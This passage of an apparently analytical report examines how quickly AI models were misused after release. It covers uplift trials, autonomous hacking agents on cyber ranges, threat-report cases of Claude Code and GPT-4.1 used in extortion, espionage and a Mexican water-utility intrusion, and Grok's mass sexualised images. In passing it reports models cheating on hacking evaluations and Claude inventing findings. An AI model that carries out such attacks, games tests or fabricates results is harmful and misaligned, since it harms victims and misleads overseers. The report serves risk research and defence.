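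Earlier trials suggest that models gave more help with written planning as they improved. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two trials from 2024 that found no significant uplift and a later one in which Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by about 2.5. The trials' designs differed too much to yield a precise trend.

### Phishing emails

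Writing a phishing email takes no manual skill, and models reached expert level at it early. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) measured how many volunteers clicked the link in emails sent to them. The rate was 12% for control emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that AI produced without help, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

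AI's apparent benefit in this experiment also depends on the comparison. Its emails look 4.5 times as effective as the control emails but no better than an expert's. A fraudster who already writes like an expert would gain speed but no extra clicks per email, while one who could only write emails like the controls might gain a great deal.

Two newer studies measured opinions instead of real clicks. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) rated AI-written emails that drew on public social media posts as somewhat more realistic than real phishing samples. The more personal an AI-written email seemed, the less suspicious people found it, so the advantage may come from the personal details as much as from the writing. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written messages, and in 36.9% of them participants said they would open the link. On a 100-point scale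 of convincingness, the most personalised messages scored only 7.6 points higher than the least personalised.

By the end of 2024, a lack of skill was largely no longer a barrier to this step of a fraud, though fraudsters still had to carry out later steps such as laundering the money.

### Enabling novices, speeding up experts and automating the task

A model can enable a novice to do something new, make an expert faster, or do the whole task itself. Enabling novices increases the number of offenders, while speeding up experts lets existing offenders do more. Full automation can do both, because skill and working hours no longer limit the number of attacks.

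A trial with only two groups can fail to separate these effects. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. If the model alone does as well as people using it, they may just be passing on its work.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, made all three comparisons among penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired 40 participants by experience and gave one member of each pair an AI agent, a model that can run tools and carry out many steps on its own. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same practice network. The researchers awarded points for each weakness according to its severity.

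| | Mean score | Reached the internal network |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 26.75 | 3 of 20 |
| People with the agent | 65.95 | 13 of 20 |
| Agent alone, one run | 76 | No |

The agent alone scored higher than the average person using it but never got past the outer part of the network. People could redirect it when it got stuck. The best individual score, 158, came from someone working without AI, so the agent did not replace the most skilled person.

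Other agents needed less help. In the university contest, the best agent would have come second and cost about $96 to run. The researchers concluded that people's poor instructions often limited the assistant more than its reasoning did. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that models answering alone often beat the novices using them.

In RAND's follow-up to the 157-person trial, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a publicly available agent, running two models that were on the market in April. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a program stopped responding. RAND published the original trial on May 28, so a product on sale the month before could already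 do what nearly all the trial's participants had failed to do.

A trial that gives novices a chatbot measures both the model's ability and the novices' ability to ask good questions and carry out the answers. Those skills matter less when an agent does the work itself, so a finding that chatbots barely helped novices no longer shows that novices cannot do harm. The user still has to install the agent, get past its safeguards and choose a target, and by mid-2026 public access to capable agents had not yet turned most beginners on the forums into competent attackers.

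### How fast agents are improving

AISI measures hacking ability partly by the length of task a model can complete with an 80% success rate, where length is the time an expert would need. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 can complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months (about 2.8-fold growth a year). By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months (almost sixfold growth a year). Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend and completed nearly all of the longest tasks, which made their limits hard to measure.

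AISI also builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack.

| Range | What the agent faces | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small company network without defenders; 32 steps, starting from inside | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 (spring 2026) |
| Cooling Tower | A second network without defenders, also starting from inside | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, the first model to solve it (spring 2026) |
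| Zero Energy | Stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra in every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol none (December 2026) |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the December result as a rapid advance since April. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

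AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so a member of the public could not expect the same performance. The range had no security team, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also reported in July that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, which may have inflated some scores. But these problems are unlikely to explain the whole difference between GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, and its successors, which always did.

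### Motive, materials and arrest

Volunteers attempt a task because researchers ask and usually pay them to, so a trial cannot show how many people want to commit the crime, or how many would persist without supervision and pay. It may show that a milestone can now be reached, but not when offenders will reach it.

Researchers also supply much of what an offender would have to find. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and materials, and their participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. In hacking trials, the organisers choose the target and make sure it is possible to break into.

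Participants also do not risk arrest. In the penetration testing study, 15 of the 20 people with an agent strayed into systems they had no permission to test, compared with two of the 20 without one. A real intruder who did that would give defenders more chances to notice, so agents might even make detection more likely. Sperisen and colleagues recommend testing agents against active defenders, who may also be using AI.

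These omissions make crime look easier than it is, but the age of the models makes it look harder. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

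## Attacks and frauds in which language models were caught in use

Cases of real offenders using language models are an important check on uplift trials, because the volunteers in those trials do not pick victims, launder money or fear arrest. AI companies find such cases by monitoring their users, and security companies find them while investigating break-ins. Both kinds of company describe some of these cases in threat reports, which usually cover who the offender seems to be, what the model did and how the company responded.

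Much of the detailed evidence comes from three Anthropic reports about misuse of Claude: *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Similar users also turn to other companies' models. In late 2025 Google found government-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia using its Gemini model throughout their attacks, according to FIR Risk's *Same AI, Different Mission*.

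### How soon after release

Anthropic often doesn't say which version of Claude an offender used, so the time between release and misuse is hard to calculate. However, several offenders used Claude Code, a programming agent that Anthropic released as a preview in February 2025 and made generally available in May. An intruder in Mexico used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

| Model and release | Misuse dated to | Longest possible lag | Offender | What the model did | Known harm |
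|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, version not named | January 2025 | Unknown | A ransomware seller, apparently with little skill | Wrote code the seller could not write | Ransomware on sale, no known victims |
| Claude Code, February 2025 | June or July 2025 | 5 months | One cybercriminal, probably experienced | Helped break into networks, sorted stolen data, wrote ransom notes | Data theft and extortion, with at least 17 organisations targeted |
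| Claude Code, February 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | 7 months | A skilled Chinese state-sponsored group | Did 80–90% of the hands-on work | A handful of about 30 targets breached |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025, alongside Claude | December 2025 to February 2026 | 10 months | An unidentified intruder | GPT analysed data; Claude built and ran tools | Records stolen from at least nine Mexican agencies |
| Claude, version not named | Spring 2026 | Unknown | One French-speaking political activist | Helped build tools and find ways in | At least 14 of 42 targets entered |

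The lags are upper bounds because offenders may have started well before anyone noticed, and others may have done the same earlier without getting caught. The underlying model may also have been newer than the product, since Anthropic replaced the models behind Claude Code during 2025. Publication adds more delay. Anthropic detected the Chinese group in September 2025 and described it in November, while its September 2026 report includes activity from December 2025.

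Detection can take a long time. A Chinese attacker used Claude for nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural systems. Anthropic found the attacker through an ad hoc search, and then built systems to better detect such activity. A developer releasing a model in three-month stages could have completed three stages during that campaign without noticing the misuse.

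Malware that a Russian-speaking developer wrote with Claude appeared on VirusTotal, a site that checks files for malicious code, within two hours of being written. Anthropic took this as a sign that the developer might already have deployed it. Malware writers also use such sites to test their work, so the upload does not prove that there was a victim.

### The extortion campaign of summer 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic described a cybercriminal who, in about a month, had used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The offender threatened to publish the data Claude Code had helped to steal, rather than locking the victims' files as ransomware does. Claude also analysed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, but Anthropic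 did not say whether anyone paid.

The Hacker News (2025) dated the campaign to July, while Anthropic later wrote that it had identified the campaign in June. Both dates are within five months of Claude Code's preview and about two months of its general release.

Anthropic called the operation sophisticated but did not assess how skilled the person behind it was. The offender had given Claude Code a file of preferred methods and target priorities, which suggests some experience. If so, the agent mainly helped the offender do more in less time. The type of product was new, since the agent could carry out commands on a victim's network instead of only suggesting them.

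### The state-linked espionage of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them.

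Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from studying a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator then reviewed the result in two to ten minutes. Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention.

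The group was well resourced and professionally coordinated, and it had built its own system for directing many copies of Claude at once. The copies used mostly standard, freely available security programs. Claude also slowed the group down by exaggerating its findings and sometimes inventing them. For example, it reported passwords that did not work, so people had to check its claims.

An agent probably appealed to a state because a government that already employs skilled hackers can use one to pursue more targets with the same staff. A trial in which novices fail would not predict this benefit.

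### The attempt on a Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations with help from Claude and GPT-4.1. The company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's material and made the case public on February 24, 2026. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, Gambit counted nine agencies and reported the theft of 195 million identities and tax records. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the figure can't be a count of living people. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations plus the water utility.

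Dragos, which specialises in securing industrial equipment, examined the attack on the water utility that serves the Monterrey area. The intruder got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Dragos reports in *AI in the Breach* that Claude found a server connecting the office network to the equipment that runs the water system, and identified the server as important although nobody had asked it to look for industrial systems. Claude tried to log in and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the industrial controls.

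Dragos based its account on more than 350 files, mostly programs that Claude had written, including one of 17,000 lines. Claude turned another from a basic version into a professional one in two days, and Dragos estimates that the AI reduced days or weeks of such work to hours. The techniques were already public, and Dragos says it has not yet seen AI agents disrupting infrastructure on their own.

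The intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, and Claude supplied what was missing. This is good evidence that a model can give an attacker expertise in an unfamiliar field, but weaker evidence that it can turn a beginner into an attacker, because nobody knows who the intruder was or how much experience they had. Reports even disagree on how many people were involved. Live Science refers to a small group, while Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* refers to a single hacker.

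GPT-4.1 was good enough for the intruder to sort stolen data and write summaries in Spanish, although OpenAI had already released GPT-5. Anthropic banned the accounts and said that Claude Opus 4.6, its latest model at the time, included tools to disrupt this sort of misuse. A newer model can thus be harder to misuse if its developer has learned from earlier cases.

### Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026

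By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that spies, criminals and activists were using AI agents. It linked one group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking operation. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records in North Africa. Its agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware, and rebuilt the malware if they had. Defenders can normally slow an attacker for a while by learning to detect its tools, but this automation could shorten that delay.

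Other cases involved people Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them used a single stolen credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. A Chinese-speaking group targeted around 50 organisations and used agents to search security equipment for unknown flaws, finding more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

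Anthropic says that these attacks used familiar methods and differed from earlier ones in how much labour they took. People directed every step of several of the worst attacks, so automation did not determine how serious an attack was.

Language models were less useful to propagandists, because they made articles easier to write but did not make an audience easier to find. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic identified drew little response from readers. The operations that reached the most real people already had state media to carry their material, such as a radio station in the Central African Republic.

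All the hacking cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models, though someone used one of them for illicit distillation (training another model on its answers). The lack of hacking cases is mildly encouraging about those models' safeguards, but the public had had access to Fable 5 for less than three months, and access to Mythos was restricted. The campaign against Vietnam lasted nine months, so one summer without known cases is limited evidence.

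### How much skill the offenders had

Anthropic's 2026 cases only partly support its conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Midnight Blizzard and ShinyHunters were established before they used Claude. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The French-speaking activist is a better example, having attacked 42 targets alone and built a searchable database of political opponents from stolen records, but Anthropic does not say what that person could do without AI.

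Anthropic's August 2025 report contains the clearest cases of unskilled offenders. In one, a UK-based seller had been offering ransomware on criminal forums since at least January, for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not write the difficult parts without Claude. This case reached the milestone of sale to other criminals, but Anthropic named no victims. Anthropic inferred the lack of skill partly from the seller's requests for help, but people often ask a model to do things they could do themselves more slowly.

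The second case concerned North Koreans who used false identities to get remote jobs at Western technology companies and earn money for their government. Such workers used to train for years at elite universities. The ones Anthropic found seemed unable to write code or a professional email without Claude, yet about 80% of their use was consistent with holding down a job. Because employers were paying for the work, this is stronger evidence that Claude made up for skills the workers lacked. The FBI estimates that all such schemes, with or without AI, bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

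Losing access to a model does not necessarily stop a crime. In October 2024, another North Korean group opened four Claude accounts to support a campaign of fake job interviews that infected software developers' computers. Anthropic banned two of the accounts before the group sent any requests, and the group abandoned the other two. Outside researchers have nonetheless counted over 140 victims of the campaign.

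A larger sample suggests that an offender's technical skill is a weak guide to the risk their use of AI creates. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account from 0 to 100 on the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was 0.28, so skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

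The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. More low-skilled and moderately skilled people were using Claude inside networks they had already entered, instead of only to prepare for an attack. Such uses remained unusual, with just 6.5% of the offenders using Claude to move between machines within a victim's network, compared with 69% who used it to develop malware or other tools.

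Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also chose accounts they knew enough about to classify, so the percentages may not apply to all banned accounts. A higher share of risky accounts could come from more dangerous offenders, from fewer harmless ones, or from investigators collecting more detail on the worst cases. The score measures how concerning a case is, not whether the attack succeeded.

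### Using somebody else's access

Some offenders avoid bans and bills by using models that other people pay for. Companies that build Claude or GPT into their own software use an API key, a kind of password that lets a program send requests billed to the key's owner. A thief who finds the key can send requests on the owner's bill too. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell a stolen key or use it for free computing power, and that the thief's activity looks like the owner's.

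The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Suspected ShinyHunters members used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. Resellers of stolen access sometimes cheat their customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave buyers a different model and stole their Anthropic login details.

Attackers also look for models that companies run on their own machines and leave exposed to the internet. In 2026 Symantec set up a decoy of such a model, which received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). Most of these were scans, attempts to use stolen keys or searches for exposed settings, so they show widespread interest in free models, not thousands of successful thefts. But one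 visitor sent the full instructions for an AI agent meant to attack further targets and install programs that mine cryptocurrency for its operators.

Stolen keys weaken gated access. The developer can still refuse a request made with a stolen key, but it has more trouble tracing the activity to an offender and may ban the victim. During a staged release, the developer may therefore attribute early misuse to a legitimate customer or miss it altogether.

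A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking sites tried to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, all of which failed. The attacker did steal access keys from a company that held keys from several AI developers. A stolen key normally gives access only to the models its owner could use. Withholding the model kept it from this attacker, but each additional partner with early access gives thieves another target.

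### A before-and-after study of ChatGPT

Named cases can't show whether crime as a whole increased after a release. *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) looked for an increase around the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It used public reports from AbuseIPDB, which covers internet addresses involved in hacking, spam and similar activity, and Chainabuse, which covers cryptocurrency scams.

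Their method, interrupted time series analysis, fits one straight line to the weekly reports before an event and another to those after it:

*Y* = β₀ + β₁ × *time* + β₂ × *after* + β₃ × *time since release*.

*Y* is the number of reports in a week, and *after* is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. β₁ is the weekly trend before the release, β₂ is the sudden jump at the release, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. The coefficients in the paper imply the following:

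| | Malicious addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to October 2023 | January 2021 to October 2023 |
| Weekly reports expected at release without a jump | About 4.6 million | About 950 |
| Jump at release | 1.12 million (24%) | 722 (76%) |
| Weekly trend before release | Up 14,110 | Up 4 |
| Weekly trend after release | Down 2,560 | Up 14 |

Both jumps are statistically significant, but the change in trend for malicious addresses is not. The change in trend for scams is only just significant, and it is not significant in a second model that accounts for the similarity between neighbouring weeks and the price of Bitcoin.

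The jumps do not show that ChatGPT caused more crime, and Luu and Samuel advise caution about causes. Anything else that changed around the same time could have caused the jumps. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, which could have led to more scams, more complaints or both. Reports would also rise if more people learned about the websites or connected their security software to them. The study has no control series, such as reports of a crime that a chatbot cannot help with, which might have revealed such a change.

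The jump also looks suspiciously large and early. Forum users were still experimenting with ChatGPT in its first months, and it is hard to see how they could have added a million malicious addresses a week almost immediately.

The equation also dates changes poorly. Suppose that weekly reports stay at 100 until a month after a release, rise to 130 for an unrelated reason, and remain there for the rest of the year. The equation would show a jump of about 21 on the release date, although reports didn't change then. It therefore can't measure an adoption lag, even if AI did contribute to the increase.

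### The FBI's complaint figures

The FBI received over 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with reported losses of more than $893 million, according to figures that Sundriyal and colleagues cite. That is an average of about $40,000 per complaint. The total is equal to about 5% of the $16.6 billion lost to all cyber-enabled crime in 2024.

These figures show that fraud in which victims or officials recognised AI had become a substantial problem by 2025. Because they cover a single year, they do not show when the fraud began or how fast it grew. They also do not identify the models used, and the category can include cloned voices and faked videos as well as text.

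Complaints can also understate or overstate the use of AI. Someone who falls for a fluent email may not know that a model wrote it, and many victims never complain. Others may blame AI for a convincing scam that a person carried out. Even an accurate count would not measure the harm that AI added. If 1,000 fraudsters switched from handwritten scripts to a language model and cheated the same number of people as before, complaints about AI fraud would rise sharply while fraud stayed the same. To isolate the effect of a release, researchers would need to know how much fraud there would have been without it.

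### What companies choose to publish and cannot see

AI companies decide which cases the public hears about. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. A company may benefit from looking vigilant, and an account of its model doing more work than a team of hackers can also advertise the model. Security companies have similar interests. Gambit, for example, announced $61 million in funding in the week before it publicised the Mexican case.

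Still, one well-documented case is enough to show that criminals could use an agent for extortion by the summer of 2025, even if the case was unusual. Some evidence also comes from outside the company concerned. Dragos examined the files from the Mexican water utility and gave a restrained account of them. In July 2026, before Anthropic's report, Microsoft described the technique behind some of the Russian group's thefts. Its account helps confirm the attacks, but not how much of the work Claude did. Companies also publish unflattering details about their products, such as that Claude invented findings and that one attacker used it for nine months.

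Threat reports from hosted services also miss offenders who have turned to open-weight models, and some of the most cautious offenders may be among them. Investigators can find such misuse from its effects, as they did with the break-ins at 395 organisations in 2026. But unless the attacker leaves files behind, as the intruder in Mexico did, they may not be able to tell whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

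Publishing only the most striking cases makes AI-assisted crime look more advanced than it usually is, while hidden use of open-weight models and stolen accounts makes it look less common than it is. Nobody knows how large either error is. The cases are most reliable for setting the latest date by which misuse had begun. Skilled offenders, for example, were using Claude Code within seven months of its preview, and possibly much sooner.

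## Misuse of image, video and voice models

Harassers can adopt a new tool much faster than hackers do. Skilled hackers were misusing Claude Code within seven months of its preview, while people were using Grok's image editor to make sexual pictures of real women about two days after its release. X, Elon Musk's social network, gave its users the editor on December 29, 2025, according to an article from The Independent on Newswav. It let anyone ask Grok, X's chatbot, to alter a photograph of a real person. Indicator reported that on December 31 the detection company Copyleaks saw roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it was watching, an estimate Copyleaks called conservative.

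Earlier image models also led to abuse, but the lags are harder to measure because nobody was counting at the time.

### Lags from 2019 to 2026

People made fake sexual pictures with Photoshop long before image models existed. The first app built to produce pictures of undressed women appeared around 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a news article on a DeepLearning.AI site. The idea of a lag between release and misuse hardly applies to such an app, because it was built for the harmful use.

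Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator with open weights, came out in 2022. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and has it taken down, began monitoring AI in early 2023. Its analysts first saw AI-made abuse images that spring, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). Offenders may well have begun making them in 2022, before the IWF was looking. The IWF does not say which model made the first images it saw. Between April and June 2023, someone on a cybercrime forum was also selling fake nudes to order.

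Realistic AI videos of child abuse followed in 2024, when the IWF found 13. It found 3,443 in 2025 and now describes such videos as commonplace. These figures don't show how soon after a model's release the abuse began, because the IWF does not link the videos to a particular product and video models improved in many small steps.

| Technology | First attempt | First confirmed harm | Sale as a ready-made service | Routine use |
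|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undressing apps, from about 2019 | At release | Unknown | At release | Unknown |
| Open image models, from 2022 | By spring 2023 | By spring 2023 | By June 2023 | Probably by early 2025 |
| Realistic video models, no single release date | By 2024 | By 2024 | Unknown | Probably 2025 |
| Grok's image editing, December 29, 2025 | Within 2 days | Within 2 days | At release | Within 10 days |

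Grok reached the third milestone at release because X itself gave users a working capability they did not need to understand, so no criminal seller had to package it first.

There is no comparable date for voice cloning. The IWF does not usually assess reports that contain only sound, so its counts would miss most abuse of voice models. The IWF has found at least one fully synthetic abuse video that included an AI-generated child's voice.

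### Counting Grok's pictures

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. The data came from a company that collects posts on X.

The editing feature was already available on December 29 and 30, which fall within the earlier nine days, so the flood began with publicity rather than with the release. On December 31 Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok's replies to other users were also public, so everybody on X could see that the feature worked and what it would do. In Rogers's terms, observability was about as high as it can be, since every request showed other users the method.

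Four analyses have estimated how much of the output was sexual. Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, extrapolated from a random sample. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) draws on about 20,000 images collected for the organisation AI Forensics. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) covers a later period, after X had imposed limits.

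| Count | Sample | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | About 20,000 images | December 25 to January 1 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images | January 1 to 7 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images | December 29 to January 8 | 65% were sexualised images of adults or children |
| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations with an image | February 19 to March 27 | About 3% produced non-consensual sexual images |

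The first three shares differ mainly because the groups counted different things. The samples were so large that chance explains almost none of the gap. The New York Times counted only women, while the Center included men and children and treated swimwear as revealing clothing. One independent researcher found 85%, according to TechSpot. None of the three groups could establish whether each picture was made with consent, and some users were editing pictures of themselves or, like Musk, joining in a joke. The estimates of 1.8 million sexualised images of women (New York Times) and three million of anyone (the Center) are therefore not counts of victims.

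The Center's figure for children is less certain. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it found 101 such images in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Given sampling error alone, the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Judging age from a synthetic picture adds further error, which nobody has measured.

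Even the lowest estimate is very large by earlier standards. Conger and colleagues compare it with MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people. According to researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego, the forum hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. At a rate of 1.8 million in nine days, Grok posted 43,000 sexualised images of women about every five hours. This compares only volume, since a video takes more work to make than a still image.

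### Grok after the limits

X limited image generation to paying users on January 8 or 9 (reports differ). On January 14, it announced that Grok's account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. The first limit came about 10 days after the feature's release, and the second came 16 days after.

Fontana and colleagues tested how well the limits held. For 37 days, they used ten accounts to collect Grok's latest public conversations at random times. They collected about two million and selected those in which Grok had generated an image. A locally run AI model flagged 2,643 of these in which a user appeared to have asked for a sexual image of a real person and Grok appeared to have complied. Human annotation lowered the estimate to about 1,500, which reduced the share of image-generating conversations from 5.3% to about 3%. This is a reason for some caution about the January estimates,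 which also relied on AI classifiers.

The fall from 41% or more to 3% exaggerates the effect of the limits. Fontana and colleagues used a narrower definition, which required a request and a real person, and X may have removed some of the worst pictures before they analysed them. The craze might also have faded without the limits. Still, the difference in definitions alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall, and Conger and colleagues report that the January 8 limit significantly reduced the number of images almost immediately.

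The abuse continued throughout the 37 days. The researchers found 1,500 cases in a sample of public posts, or about 40 a day in that sample alone. Of the target entries they recorded, 80.9% were feminine-presenting people. Celebrities made up 23.9% and private individuals 22.7%. The limits also did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that users could still generate sexual content in private.

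### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures

The IWF has the longest series of counts, but they cover only what its analysts find, recognise and assess, not everything offenders make. Under British law, the IWF treats an AI image that is indistinguishable from a photograph in the same way as a photograph.

The measured growth in AI-generated child sexual abuse material depends heavily on whether one counts reports or individual images and videos. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 AI-made images and videos for 2025, a rise of 14%. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives a 154% rise in reports for the same year. Both figures can be right because a report can contain a single picture or a large collection. The 14% rise implies a total of about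 7,000 images and videos for 2024, nearly all of them still images.

| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| Images and videos together | About 7,000 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Still images | About 7,000 | 4,586 | Down by about a third |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |

The number of still images assessed by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) then rose again, to 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in the whole of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). That is 2.8 times the average for a half-year of 2025. (The IWF's own annual figure is slightly higher, at 4,586.) The series fell by a third and then nearly tripled, which does not look like the early part of an S-curve. One large collection can change the count, and the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*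 mentions creators who produce large sets of pictures of the same child.

Video is the clearest case of fast growth. The IWF found 1,286 AI videos in the first half of 2025, up from two in the same period of 2024, according to The Japan Times. The full-year total implies more than 2,100 in the second half. In 2025, 65% of the AI videos fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos.

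AI images were only about 1% of the 449,298 child abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025, though the true share is probably higher. AI images used to have a recognisable glossy look, but by 2025 many were as grainy and badly lit as real ones, and analysts often recognise a fake only because they already know the victim it depicts. The count may therefore miss a growing share of AI images as models improve.

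Victims' reports of faked sexual images have also risen, and these don't depend on analysts spotting a fake. British children can ask Report Remove to help take down sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 the service received 420 reports of images that the child believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

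### Thousands of models of particular people

Users can retrain an open-weight image model on pictures of one person and share the result. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 such variants depicting identifiable people on two public sites, Civitai and Hugging Face, with most on Civitai. The variants had been downloaded about 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 examined more closely, 96% depicted women.

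The count relies largely on the label "Celebrity", which uploaders apply to their own variants on Civitai. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures and instead judged each variant's purpose from its name, tags and description. Many descriptions indicated sexual use although the sites' rules forbade it, but some variants may serve satire or fan art. Download figures also don't measure the number of victims or users, because one person can download a hundred variants without opening them or use a single variant to make thousands of pictures. The count excludes variants that circulate privately.

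Hawkins and colleagues write that few people retrained open image models before 2024, because it was expensive and hard to control. Cheaper methods then made retraining possible on a good home computer, and new variants appeared faster after Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open model, in August 2024. Harm began within months of Stable Diffusion, the first open release, but harm from retrained models took about two years to reach a large scale because offenders had to wait for someone to make the skilled part easy, much as they did with ransomware.

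By then, sexual deepfakes had reached schools. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of American high school students had heard of one of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had some experience with one.

### Why image abuse spread so quickly

A sexual picture of a classmate does harm as soon as other people see it, whereas a phishing email gains the sender nothing until somebody answers it, and stolen data gains the thief nothing until somebody pays. The harasser doesn't need a partner, a buyer or a way to launder money, and so avoids most of the bottlenecks that slow down a new criminal business.

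A humiliating picture can hurt even when it is obviously fake, whereas a deepfake meant for fraud fails if the victim notices a flaw. Image models therefore became good enough for harassment before they were good enough for deception. Everybody on X could see that Grok had made the images, because Grok posted them under its own name, but women still objected publicly and demanded that they be deleted.

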